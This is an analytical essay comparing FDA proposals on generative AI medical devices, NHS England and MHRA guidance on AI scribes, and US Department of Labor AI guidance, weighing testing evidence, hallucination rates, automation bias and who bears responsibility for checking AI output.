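The cheapest method is retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on information from past patients. The cases are real, but the records may lack information the device asks for. If the insulin chatbot asks whether the patient has eaten and nobody recorded that, the test can't continue as a real conversation would.

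In shadow deployment, the device runs during real patient care, but clinicians don't see its outputs. This shows how the device performs on current patients, but not whether clinicians would follow bad advice from it.

The next method uses trained actors who play patients and can respond to whatever the device asks. Actors working from a script may be more orderly than someone who is frightened or in pain. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. In FDA's fourth option, clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases, and they may or may not know which answers came from the device.

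A prospective study, which may be a randomized trial, follows new patients while the device is used in their care. It is the most expensive method and the best for measuring what happens when people rely on the output. FDA wouldn't require one for every device. Going without one seems reasonable for a product that suggests a cream for poison ivy, but much less so for one that adjusts insulin.

Many generated answers have no single correct version, so FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. The choice could determine whether a device passes. For example, if a device departs from the panel's view in 6% of cases and the median clinician does so in 8%, the device does better than the clinician, but under the panel standard FDA would still have to decide whether 6% is acceptable.

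Proving even that difference would take many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 6% and 8% at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 2,500 cases in each group. Detecting a gap between 5% and 10% would take about 430 per group. FDA asks for advice on sample sizes in its twelfth question, and the answer will largely determine how expensive the approach is.

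### Updates from the foundation model's developer

The FDA discusses updates to the foundation model in more depth than either education department does. In question 24, it asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to these updates, and it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible tools. A manufacturer might negotiate the right to keep using one version of a model until it has tested the next.

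FDA would allow some changes without a new application if the manufacturer had described them in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews when it authorizes the device. The manufacturer could then run the original benchmarks on the updated device and compare the results. This works best for changes the manufacturer makes itself, because it is harder to plan for an update when another company decides its timing and content.

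Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. The idea is good, but results vary from run to run. A device with a 5% chance of error on each of 200 test cases will average ten errors a night, and it could easily make 15 on one night by chance. Making 15 every night for a week would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Nightly testing can therefore reveal a moderate decline within days, but not after a single night.

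FDA also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a foundation model's developer would give FDA confidential information about the model. According to Innolitics, the file could include the training data's origins, known failures in health care and commitments to give notice of updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and that manufacturers would still have to show that their own devices are safe and effective.

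The weakness is that developers have little reason to take part. FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a general-purpose model developer's business, and disclosure could expose trade secrets or create legal risks. Device manufacturers might persuade developers to take part by choosing models that come with a master file, but only if they have several good models to choose from.

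### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

In its most important proposal, FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterward. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

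Innolitics strongly favors the trade and proposed something similar at FDA's advisory committee meeting in 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a product at one moment, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to companies that would save money under the proposal, but its argument about updates is sound, because no study before sale can detect a fault introduced by a new model six months later.

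The argument is weaker for faults that are present from the start. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 0.5% of its answers. A study of 1,000 past cases before sale would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one such error, without harming anybody. Now suppose the device is sold without that study and gives 50,000 answers a month, of which clinicians review 200. They have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the first month, during which patients receive about 250. Some errors will also look correct to a reviewer, such as a missed cancer that may become obvious only much later.

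Innolitics says the trade would give FDA more evidence. It probably would over several years, but FDA would have less evidence when the first patients use the device. The trade is therefore much easier to defend for the strep software than for the insulin chatbot. FDA already suggests scaling its evidence requirements to a device's place on the grid, and it could limit the trade the same way.

Lenz doubts that FDA will go through with it. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience FDA has been reluctant to authorize devices on that basis. Lenz also points out that under current quality rules a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device's performance can decline without any discrete change by the manufacturer. FDA may need new rules, and possibly new legal powers,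 to require continuous monitoring.

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, also called for manufacturer accountability and supported change control plans, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

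Providers benefit from this position because it would reduce their liability. They are still right about most of the testing, which manufacturers are much better placed to do. But monitoring can't work without providers, because they are often the only ones who learn that a patient got worse. A workable system would make the manufacturer responsible for finding faults and give clinicians a quick way to report them.

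### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

Some software for clinicians avoids all of this because the law doesn't treat it as a device. Congress created the exemption in 2016, before ChatGPT. To qualify, software must give health professionals recommendations based on medical information, and it must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding how to treat a patient.

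FDA explains how it applies this test in its final guidance on clinical decision support software, dated January 29, 2026. Unlike the discussion paper, the guidance states FDA's settled view.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI tool which antibiotic to give a patient who has pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and weak kidneys. The tool lists three options, quotes the relevant guideline for each and shows the kidney result it used. The doctor can compare the advice with the guideline and the patient's record, so the tool has a good case for exemption. If it gave only a drug name and a confidence score, the doctor would have nothing to review. The insulin chatbot can't qualify in any form, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals.

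FDA treats automation bias as a threat to independent review, particularly when time is short. A doctor who must act within minutes can't realistically read the guideline first, so software for urgent decisions generally remains a device. In its 2022 guidance, FDA also warned that a single answer may encourage more automation bias than a list of options, and it treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. Under the more permissive 2026 version, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Companies therefore don't have to add bad options to a list, but doctors lose a reason to stop and compare.

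FDA assumes somewhat different things about clinicians in the two documents. Under the decision support test, a clinician needs only the information and time to review a recommendation. FDA doesn't ask the company to show that clinicians do so, or that they catch mistakes, which only trials can establish. In the discussion paper, FDA includes automation bias among the things to test and suggests extra caution with measurements and laboratory results that users can't verify. FDA was even more doubtful in its 2025 briefing, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, where it warned that clinicians may not understand how to oversee such a device.

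The contrast isn't complete, because the discussion paper's grid also places software lower when a health professional supervises it, so FDA is relying on clinicians there too. FDA also can't abandon the decision support test, because Congress wrote it into law. But the practical difference is large. If the company behind the strep software changed it to recommend an antibiotic instead of drafting the prescription, and displayed the test result and the guideline, the software might escape FDA review altogether. That change in requirements would be more abrupt than the jump the Chamber fears within the grid.

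The test also suits older software better than generative AI. When a conventional program applies a published formula, a doctor can follow every step. A language model can cite a real guideline and still misapply it, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. A careful doctor can catch a misapplied guideline, but can't tell from reading the sources whether the tool would recommend a different drug if given the same patient again.

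## NHS England's guidance on AI note-taking in consultations

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, and the NHS in England relies on a doctor or nurse to review and approve it. The FDA's exemption for decision support software likewise depends on a clinician being able to review the advice. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 different scribes in use across the NHS in England.

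### From conversation to medical record

A microphone in the room or on a phone captures the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then selects what seems clinically relevant and writes the note. Many products also draft a letter, suggest clinical codes (standard labels for conditions and treatments) and enter the result in the patient's record.

Each step can add errors. A badly placed microphone loses words. Speech recognition can confuse two drugs with similar names, and it may do worse with some accents or with speech disorders. Drafting is harder to get right because it takes judgment about what to leave out, as the 2026 review *For the record* points out, whereas a transcript only has to match what people said. Someone transferring the note manually can paste it into the wrong patient's record.

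Stanciuc describes errors by AI scribes collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was wrongly told they had nerve damage. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Patients often noticed the errors themselves.

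### How NHS England describes the errors

NHS England published its first guidance on these products in April 2025, mainly for the managers who run hospital and clinic IT. The current text, Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, dates from after July 29, 2026. It lists three challenges:

- Accuracy: products may struggle with complex terms, abbreviations, fast speech and some accents.
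- Contextual understanding: a product might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.
- Completeness: gaps in a note can mislead the next person who reads it.

This list covers mishearing and omission well but gives much less attention to hallucination, a word that doesn't appear in Version 3. NHS England warns of "incorrect information", but attributes it to difficult speech and misunderstood context. Neither explains the invented Prozac instruction. A hospital that planned its tests from this list would try strong accents and rare drug names, but might not check for made-up sentences after a clear conversation in a quiet room.

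NHS England also overlooks run-to-run variation. It lists consistency as a benefit of scribes and expects them to reduce "variability and errors" in records. A scribe may well make notes look more alike by putting them under the same headings, but a language model could still include an allergy in one draft and omit it from another draft of the same conversation.

The advice on updates is better. NHS England wants organizations to keep auditing notes after a product goes into use, with data they collect independently of the manufacturer. It also asked for contracts that let buyers deal with new risks "at AI model update milestones" in its July letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). England's Department for Education has asked for nothing so specific. Both NHS documents name automation bias as a risk.

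### When a scribe becomes a medical device

The guidance on whether an AI scribe is a medical device has changed since 2025. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the first version of the guidance, explained that a scribe would be a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. NHS England then set up a national registry of suppliers. The original notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required every supplier on it to have Class 1 device status, the lowest-risk class.

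On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, took a narrower view. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe isn't a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for conditions that someone named aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments or orders tests by itself. Bristows, another law firm, notes that NHS England removed its own explanation of the law from its guidance.

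A scribe that only summarizes can still count as a medical device because of what its maker claims about it. In one of MHRA's nine examples, the company advertises that such a scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and adding a disclaimer elsewhere doesn't change the classification.

MHRA says that unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose, so hallucinations alone don't make it a medical device. It calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour of GenAI" and still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design. In 2024, FDA worried that an invented diagnosis could make a summarizing product function as a device. MHRA's rule is easier to apply because a product's legal status doesn't change with each output. The drawback is that a scribe that often invents diagnoses can stay outside device regulation as long as those diagnoses are unintended.

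According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. The complaint is fair, but patients have probably lost less protection than it suggests. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so Class 1 status never meant that anyone independent had tested a scribe. Fortune (2025) reported that a Class 1 AI tool wrote a false diagnosis, which a medical practice let into a patient's record even though a clinician was required to review it.

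The rules may change again. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reported in October that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on AI in health care.

### DCB0129 and DCB0160 in plain words

Safety requirements apply to every digital product in the health service, whether or not it is a medical device. For an ordinary AI scribe, the main requirements are two clinical safety standards.

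DCB0129 requires the supplier to work out how its product could harm patients, list each danger in a hazard log with the measures that reduce it, and argue in a written safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 requires the hospital or clinic to do the same for its own setting. Both assessments are necessary because a scribe that works well in a quiet consulting room may do badly in a crowded emergency department. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in risk management, leads the work.

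These standards make people think about errors in advance, but neither sets a maximum error rate. Following them also takes expertise that a small practice may not have. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed example hazard logs among the help it would publish during 2026 and 2027, so early adopters had to start without them.

The registry doesn't fill the gap, because suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete, endorses none of them and leaves all decisions to local organizations. The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had 30 by the middle of the year, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

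| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Complete DCB0129; provide evidence of benefit in real NHS care; add safeguards against misuse; report on performance; if the product is a device, report serious incidents to MHRA |
| Health organization | Complete DCB0160 and a data protection assessment; appoint a clinical safety officer; connect the scribe to the patient record; train staff; audit notes |
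| Clinical safety officer | Identify hazards such as missing or incorrect information; oversee the hazard log and safety case |
| Individual clinician | Use only products the organization has approved; review, correct and approve each output before anyone relies on it |

The health organization also carries much of the legal risk. NHS England warns that a hospital or practice may be liable for harm from an AI scribe's error because it can't hand its duty of care to a supplier. It can try to recover the money through its contract with the supplier.

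### A wrong dose, check by check

Suppose a GP tells a patient with a painful inflammatory condition to take 15 mg of the steroid prednisolone a day. The speech recognition software transcribes this as "50 mg", and the draft note repeats the error. The dose looks plausible because doctors prescribe 50 mg for some other conditions.

The supplier should have anticipated this error under DCB0129. Its hazard log probably has an entry for wrong doses, and a good supplier might have made the product highlight every dose for confirmation. If this one didn't, the next chance to catch the error was at the registry. NHS England would have confirmed that the supplier had submitted a safety case, but wouldn't have tested the scribe on similar-sounding numbers. The practice could have run such a test for DCB0160, but more likely it copied the hazard into its own log and wrote "clinician reviews the note"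 as the control.

So the GP has to catch the error. They may remember saying 15, particularly if they read the note straight away, but remembering is harder after ten more patients. Comparing the note with the transcript won't help, because the transcript is wrong too. Only the recording would show what the GP said, and the practice may not have kept it. NHS England sensibly tells buyers to ask how long a product stores the audio.

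Once the GP approves the note, later checks will catch the error only by chance. If the GP typed the prescription separately, the pharmacist sees the correct 15 mg and has no reason to call. The patient might notice the wrong number in a letter. An audit of 20 notes from a week's 1,000 has a 2% chance of including this one, and the auditor would still need the recording to find the error. If nobody catches it, the error stays in the record, and a month later a different doctor might adjust the dose from 50 mg.

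The guidance creates several safeguards, but only the GP's review checks the individual note before it enters the record.

### How many errors reach the clinician?

NHS England tells organizations to ask suppliers for rates of errors and omissions but doesn't say what rate is acceptable. The most detailed published figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). It describes 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each using GPT-4 to write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Fifty doctors helped check the 450 notes. Two reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

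Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) should have been included in the notes but were missing, and 286 of these omissions were major.

The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and notes averaged about 29 sentences. The totals work out to about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. At those rates, a doctor with 30 patients a day would have to find about six major hallucinations and 19 major omissions. Omissions are also harder to spot, because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

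These averages include methods that failed, so they don't describe any real product. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, compared with four in an earlier setup without that step. Extracting the facts first seems sensible, so a supplier could make a similar change and release a much worse scribe without meaning to. One of the best setups had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, although with so few notes, the true share of notes with a major omission could still be as high as 11%.

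Asgari and colleagues concluded that their best results were better than human note-taking, which an earlier study had found to produce one error and four omissions per note. This is encouraging, and AI scribes shouldn't have to be perfect when doctors aren't. But the two studies counted errors separately, and Asgari and colleagues were improving their own product. They also started from written transcripts, so they couldn't measure speech-recognition errors. The prednisolone error would have counted as correct because the note matched the transcript.

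*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates. Asgari and colleagues' figure is at the bottom of that range.

Tests of commercial scribes in Ontario included the speech recognition step. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that evaluators used simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Twelve of 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy. Because these figures count products rather than notes, they don't show how often a doctor would see such errors. The findings apply to versions in use through summer 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organization. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario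 Government* (2026) reports that evaluators noted the inaccuracies during bidding, and the suppliers still won approval. England's registry involves less testing than Ontario's process did.

### Does reviewing the notes use up the time saved?

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) claims that AI scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. Assuming ten words per sentence and a reading speed of 200 words a minute, a doctor would need about a minute and a half to read a 29-sentence note. Unless the claimed saving already allows for review, reading the note would use up at least half of it, before any corrections.

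Measured time savings are mostly real but small. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 simulation of primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but encounters weren't significantly shorter overall once reviewing and editing were included. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which followed one American medical group, found a saving of 13.6 minutes a day in computer logs. That is a little over an hour in a five-day week, though most of the clinicians believed they were saving several hours. The log figure covers only frequent users, so the average for everyone may be lower.

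Randomized trials are stronger evidence. Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 American physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual practice. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that task load on a standard questionnaire fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which time spent on notes fell by about 9.5% and physicians had to correct some clinically significant errors. A doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on notes would save less than nine minutes at that rate. Across studies, the meta-analysis found an average saving of 0.24 standard deviations, but the range included both a large saving and a moderate loss.

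Scribes may help more with strain than with time. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a 2025 study of 263 clinicians in six American health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, and burnout did not change significantly in the medical group that saved 13.6 minutes. Still, the lower task load in the randomized trial makes some benefit plausible. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from scratch.

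On this evidence, clinicians still save time after reviewing notes, but much less than they think. The studies timed the checking clinicians did, which may be less than NHS England asks for. If some of them skimmed the drafts, part of the measured saving came from cutting short the review that is supposed to keep patients safe. NHS England plans a center of excellence with hospitals that have already used scribes successfully, and it could measure minutes saved and errors missed in the same clinics.

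## US Department of Labor guidance in 2024 and 2026

The US Department of Labor's October 2024 guidance on AI at work gave nearly all the checking to employers and AI developers, but its February 2026 guidance gave most of it to workers. NHS England also relies on the person who reads the output, but it supports the doctor's review with audits and safety cases. The Labor Department's 2026 guidance has no similar safeguards.

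### Eight principles for employers and developers

The eight principles in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* respond to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In brief, they are:

- Worker empowerment: Workers and their representatives have a real say in how employers choose, use and oversee AI.
- Ethical development: Developers design and train AI in ways that protect workers.
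- Governance and human oversight: Organizations have clear procedures for supervising and evaluating AI.
- Transparency: Employers tell workers and job seekers which systems they use.
- Employment rights: AI doesn't undermine rights on pay, safety, discrimination or joining a union.
- Enabling workers: AI helps people do their jobs and makes the jobs better.
- Support: Employers retrain workers whose jobs change because of AI.
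- Data: Employers collect only the worker data they need, and protect it.

The principles apply to AI in general, which the department defined as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes software that sets shifts, scores job applicants or tracks how fast someone packs boxes. The department defined generative AI in its glossary but didn't mention it in any of its recommendations. It also didn't describe any of the six behaviors on the checklist.

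That is a little surprising, since ChatGPT had been out for almost two years and the US Department of Education had warned of "false facts" in May 2023. But the Labor Department was mainly concerned with how employers might use software on workers, such as monitoring them so closely that they skip rest breaks, which has little to do with a chatbot inventing facts.

### Why an error rate is different from bias

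The department listed "high error rates in certain workplace contexts" and discrimination as separate risks, and it asked developers to assess both and publish the results.

The distinction matters because a tool can treat groups equally and still be inaccurate. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, an audit that only compares the two groups would find no problem, just as it would find none if applicants were chosen by lottery.

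The department said developers should test for accuracy, validity and reliability, but its most specific testing advice for employers concerned bias. It said employers should audit a system for unequal effects on protected groups before using it, publish the results and keep monitoring. It also recommended regular independent audits, which could reveal poor accuracy, but it didn't say what to measure. An employer that followed the advice would probably learn more about a system's fairness than about how often it was wrong.

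### Human oversight of employment decisions

The department wrote that employers should not "rely solely" on AI for significant employment decisions and should ensure "meaningful human oversight" of any decision that AI supports. Significant decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, scheduling, discipline and dismissal.

The department didn't define "meaningful". A manager who approved 50 AI-recommended rejections in ten minutes would spend 12 seconds on each, and the employer could still say a human made the decisions. The department's other advice makes this harder. The department says employers should record which decisions AI informs, offer a way to appeal to a human, and train the people who oversee these decisions to interpret AI output. It says they should also tell workers and job seekers in advance that they intend to use AI, and explain its role in plain language if it is a principal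 basis for a decision.

Appeals are particularly useful for correcting errors because the person affected often knows something the manager doesn't. For example, an applicant whom a tool has wrongly marked as unlicensed can show their license. The department wanted people to be able to see and correct the data behind such decisions "where feasible".

None of this guidance was binding. The department described the practices as examples employers could follow, and said an employer could commit to the principles without adopting any of the practices.

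The department's October 2024 principles are no longer on its website. In January 2025, Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that the department had pulled guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump ordered a review of Biden-era AI policies. The following month, the law firm Cooley's alert *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) listed the October 2024 principles among the removed documents. In 2026, the department's main AI page lists only a compliance plan, its AI strategies and an inventory of its own AI uses.

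An employer can still find and follow a saved copy, but the department has abandoned the advice. As Cooley points out, federal, state and local discrimination laws still apply to AI, so the removal took away an explanation of good practice but no legal rights.

### What the 2026 framework tells workers about AI

The U.S. Department of Labor's next text on AI skills was *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (2025), a letter dated August 26 that encouraged states and local boards to spend federal job-training funds on teaching those skills. The letter outlined five training topics and said learners should understand their "accountability" for how they use AI outputs. It didn't mention hallucination. Its closest reference to run-to-run variation was in a list of computer skills, which included examining AI content for "accuracy, validity, reproducibility,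 or reliability", but it didn't explain why reproducibility might be a problem.

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) expanded the five topics into its AI Literacy Framework, which it issued on February 13 as Training and Employment Notice 07-25. The department addressed the notice to state agencies, community colleges, job centers and other organizations that train people, and calls it voluntary guidance. The five topics are how AI works, what it is used for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. The framework also gives seven principles for teaching them, including hands-on practice and frequent updates to the material.

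The 2026 framework is mainly about generative AI, which the U.S. Department of Labor describes much better than it did in 2024. The department explains that AI generates responses from statistical patterns, which can produce "different outputs from the same input". This is the plainest explanation of that variation for ordinary users in any of the education, health or labor guidance. The department also warns that AI can produce "confident but incorrect outputs", uses the word "hallucinations", and notes that the wording of a request affects the answer.

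The framework therefore covers hallucination, variation and sensitivity to wording, but leaves out sycophancy and the errors that agents carry forward. The department writes that new tools appear every few months and old ones become obsolete, so training must keep up, but it doesn't warn that a tool can change while keeping the same name.

The department also gives no advice on handling the variation it describes. It says workers "must cross-check" output against trusted sources or known information, look for gaps and faulty logic, and apply their own judgment. These checks can catch a false statement but can't show that a second run would have given a different recommendation, and the department doesn't suggest asking the same question twice.

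The guidance deserves some credit for mentioning that AI output varies, because people don't like hearing about it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, showed 1,503 Americans sample explanations of AI and had them highlight what they found helpful or unhelpful. Text about AI giving inconsistent results did particularly badly. A company that wrote its product notices to please users would probably leave out the inconsistency.

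### From the employer to the worker

The 2024 principles gave workers a say in oversight, but the only workers with a duty to check anything were managers who used AI to make decisions. Under the 2026 framework, workers "remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools". They must also protect confidential data, follow workplace policies and take more care when the stakes are higher.

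The department now asks much less of employers. It suggests that they review where staff already use AI, decide how much people in each role need to know, offer practice, give clear internal guidance and train managers to supervise teams that use AI. It doesn't ask them to test a product, measure its error rate, audit it or give workers time to check its output.

This shift comes partly from a change of subject. In 2024, the department wrote about AI that employers use on workers, and in 2026 it wrote about AI that workers use themselves. It is reasonable to hold an office worker responsible for sending a chatbot's email draft unread, but less reasonable if the employer chose the tool, required everyone to use it and set targets that leave no time for checking.

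The department's own course shows how easily guidance can overlook the employer's responsibility. In March 2026, the department launched a free seven-day course by text message, built with the education technology company Arist. According to its announcement, *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*, the content aligns directly with the framework's five topics. *Make America AI Ready*, by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, reproduces and reviews the full text. One quiz question describes a coworker who submits an AI-written report containing a made-up statistic, and asks who is responsible. The options are the AI tool, the company that made it and the coworker. The correct answer is the coworker, and the options do not include the employer, which may not have trained the coworker.

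### Does a training document need worker protections?

*Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* (2026), an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that the framework doesn't discuss worker protections or safeguards against discrimination, a departure from the Biden administration's approach. Before the framework existed, a manager at the National Employment Law Project, a labor advocacy group, made a broader complaint in the group's *Trump's rollback of AI guardrails leaves US workers at real risk*, objecting that the new policy "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers".

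The framework can be defended as a training document. Axios' *Labor Department unveils AI literacy framework* (2026) described it as a voluntary playbook with no new requirements for companies or workers. Ballard Spahr's law firm summary, *Department of Labor Issues “AI Literacy” Framework for Workers, Employers, and Educators*, says the department mainly wants workers to get exposure to AI and training in it. A community college that wants to teach people to use a chatbot doesn't need a chapter on audits, and a longer document might have fewer readers.

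This is a good defense of the framework's length, but not of everything it omits. Training in AI literacy could easily cover what workers can do when AI is used to judge them. Castleman and colleagues praised the text-message course for stressing verification, but found very little in it about hiring, performance monitoring or layoffs. They suggested adding a quiz question about what workers can do if their employer requires everyone to use AI and can monitor them through it.

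The reply would also be stronger if the department had kept separate advice for employers. It removed the 2024 principles and has not replaced them on its AI page, so employers are left with a training document that was not written to advise them. Restoring a short page for employers would answer most of the objection without changing the framework.

Some unions have negotiated protections through contracts, which are binding, unlike the department's 2024 principles. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that the Culinary Workers Union got casinos to agree to give workers advance notice of new technology, much as the principles recommended. But the president of a teachers' union told the outlet that only about 10% of American workers have a union.

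### Do clearer prompts give better results?

The department tells workers to give a chatbot a goal, background, relevant data and a clear format, and to avoid vague requests. Much of this is good advice. Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when information arrives in pieces over several messages, so a worker who puts everything into the first message should do better.

Wording seems to matter less, since mild rewording had little effect on most models in the same study. The advice to be complete therefore has better support than the advice to phrase things skillfully.

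Workers report gains from rewriting prompts. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and 30 of them described writing or revising prompts as part of their critical thinking. One teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, asked for some and got a better picture. But the survey had no comparison group, and the teacher's success depended on noticing what was missing.

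Clear prompts can't supply facts that a model doesn't have, as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays showed. Nor do they remove run-to-run variation.

The text-message course goes much further than the framework, telling workers that "better results are completely in your control", which is false. In one quiz, a friend gets junk from an AI tool, and the answer marked correct is that the prompt was probably too vague. A worker who believes this may respond to a wrong answer by rewriting the question until the answer looks better, instead of looking the fact up.

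The advice on what to do next is also doubtful. The framework recommends follow-up prompts, and the course tells workers not to start over if the output isn't what they wanted. A follow-up is fine for a small change of tone, but once a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues' results support starting a new one with all the information in a single message.

### Can workers spot errors with their own knowledge?

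The framework's checks depend heavily on what workers already know. This works for a payroll clerk reading an AI summary of payroll rules. But the department also recommends AI for answering questions, finding background information and creating learning materials, which people mostly want when they don't know the subject. Workers can still check the output against a trusted source, but this takes time.

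Lee and colleagues asked the 319 workers they studied for real examples of using AI, and whether they had thought critically in each one. The workers said they had in 555 of 936 examples, or 59%. Critical thinking included setting goals and rewriting prompts, so they presumably checked facts in a smaller share. In written answers, 114 workers described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources that the AI had cited. Obstacles included time pressure, a belief that checking wasn't part of the job, and difficulty improving answers in unfamiliar fields.

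According to the summary of the results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), workers who were confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output reported more. General trust in AI did not significantly predict critical thinking.

This pattern is awkward for the framework because the people who most need to check an answer are those who know least about the subject, and they are also likely to have little confidence in their ability. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, warns that such people may disengage, but notes that researchers are still testing what causes this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise concludes from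 earlier research that users often disengage "precisely when such oversight is most needed".

The survey is limited evidence about American workplaces. Only 20 of the 319 participants lived in the United States, and about 72% were under 35. The researchers also showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about their own, which may have led them to recall more of it. Above all, the survey measured whether people thought they were careful, not whether they found errors.

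Kelley and colleagues, at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed a more representative American sample in May 2025, though the survey covered personal use as well as work. About 70% of respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so most workers will already be familiar with the framework's basic warning. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter compared results with other sources, and 11% checked when something looked suspicious.

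Checking only suspicious answers misses convincing hallucinations. Some respondents asked for instructions on how to check quickly. Another didn't check at all, explaining, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Employers can help by allowing time for checking, but the framework doesn't include that recommendation.

Studies provide better evidence when they plant errors and count how many of them people find. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They changed their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct outputs (17%).

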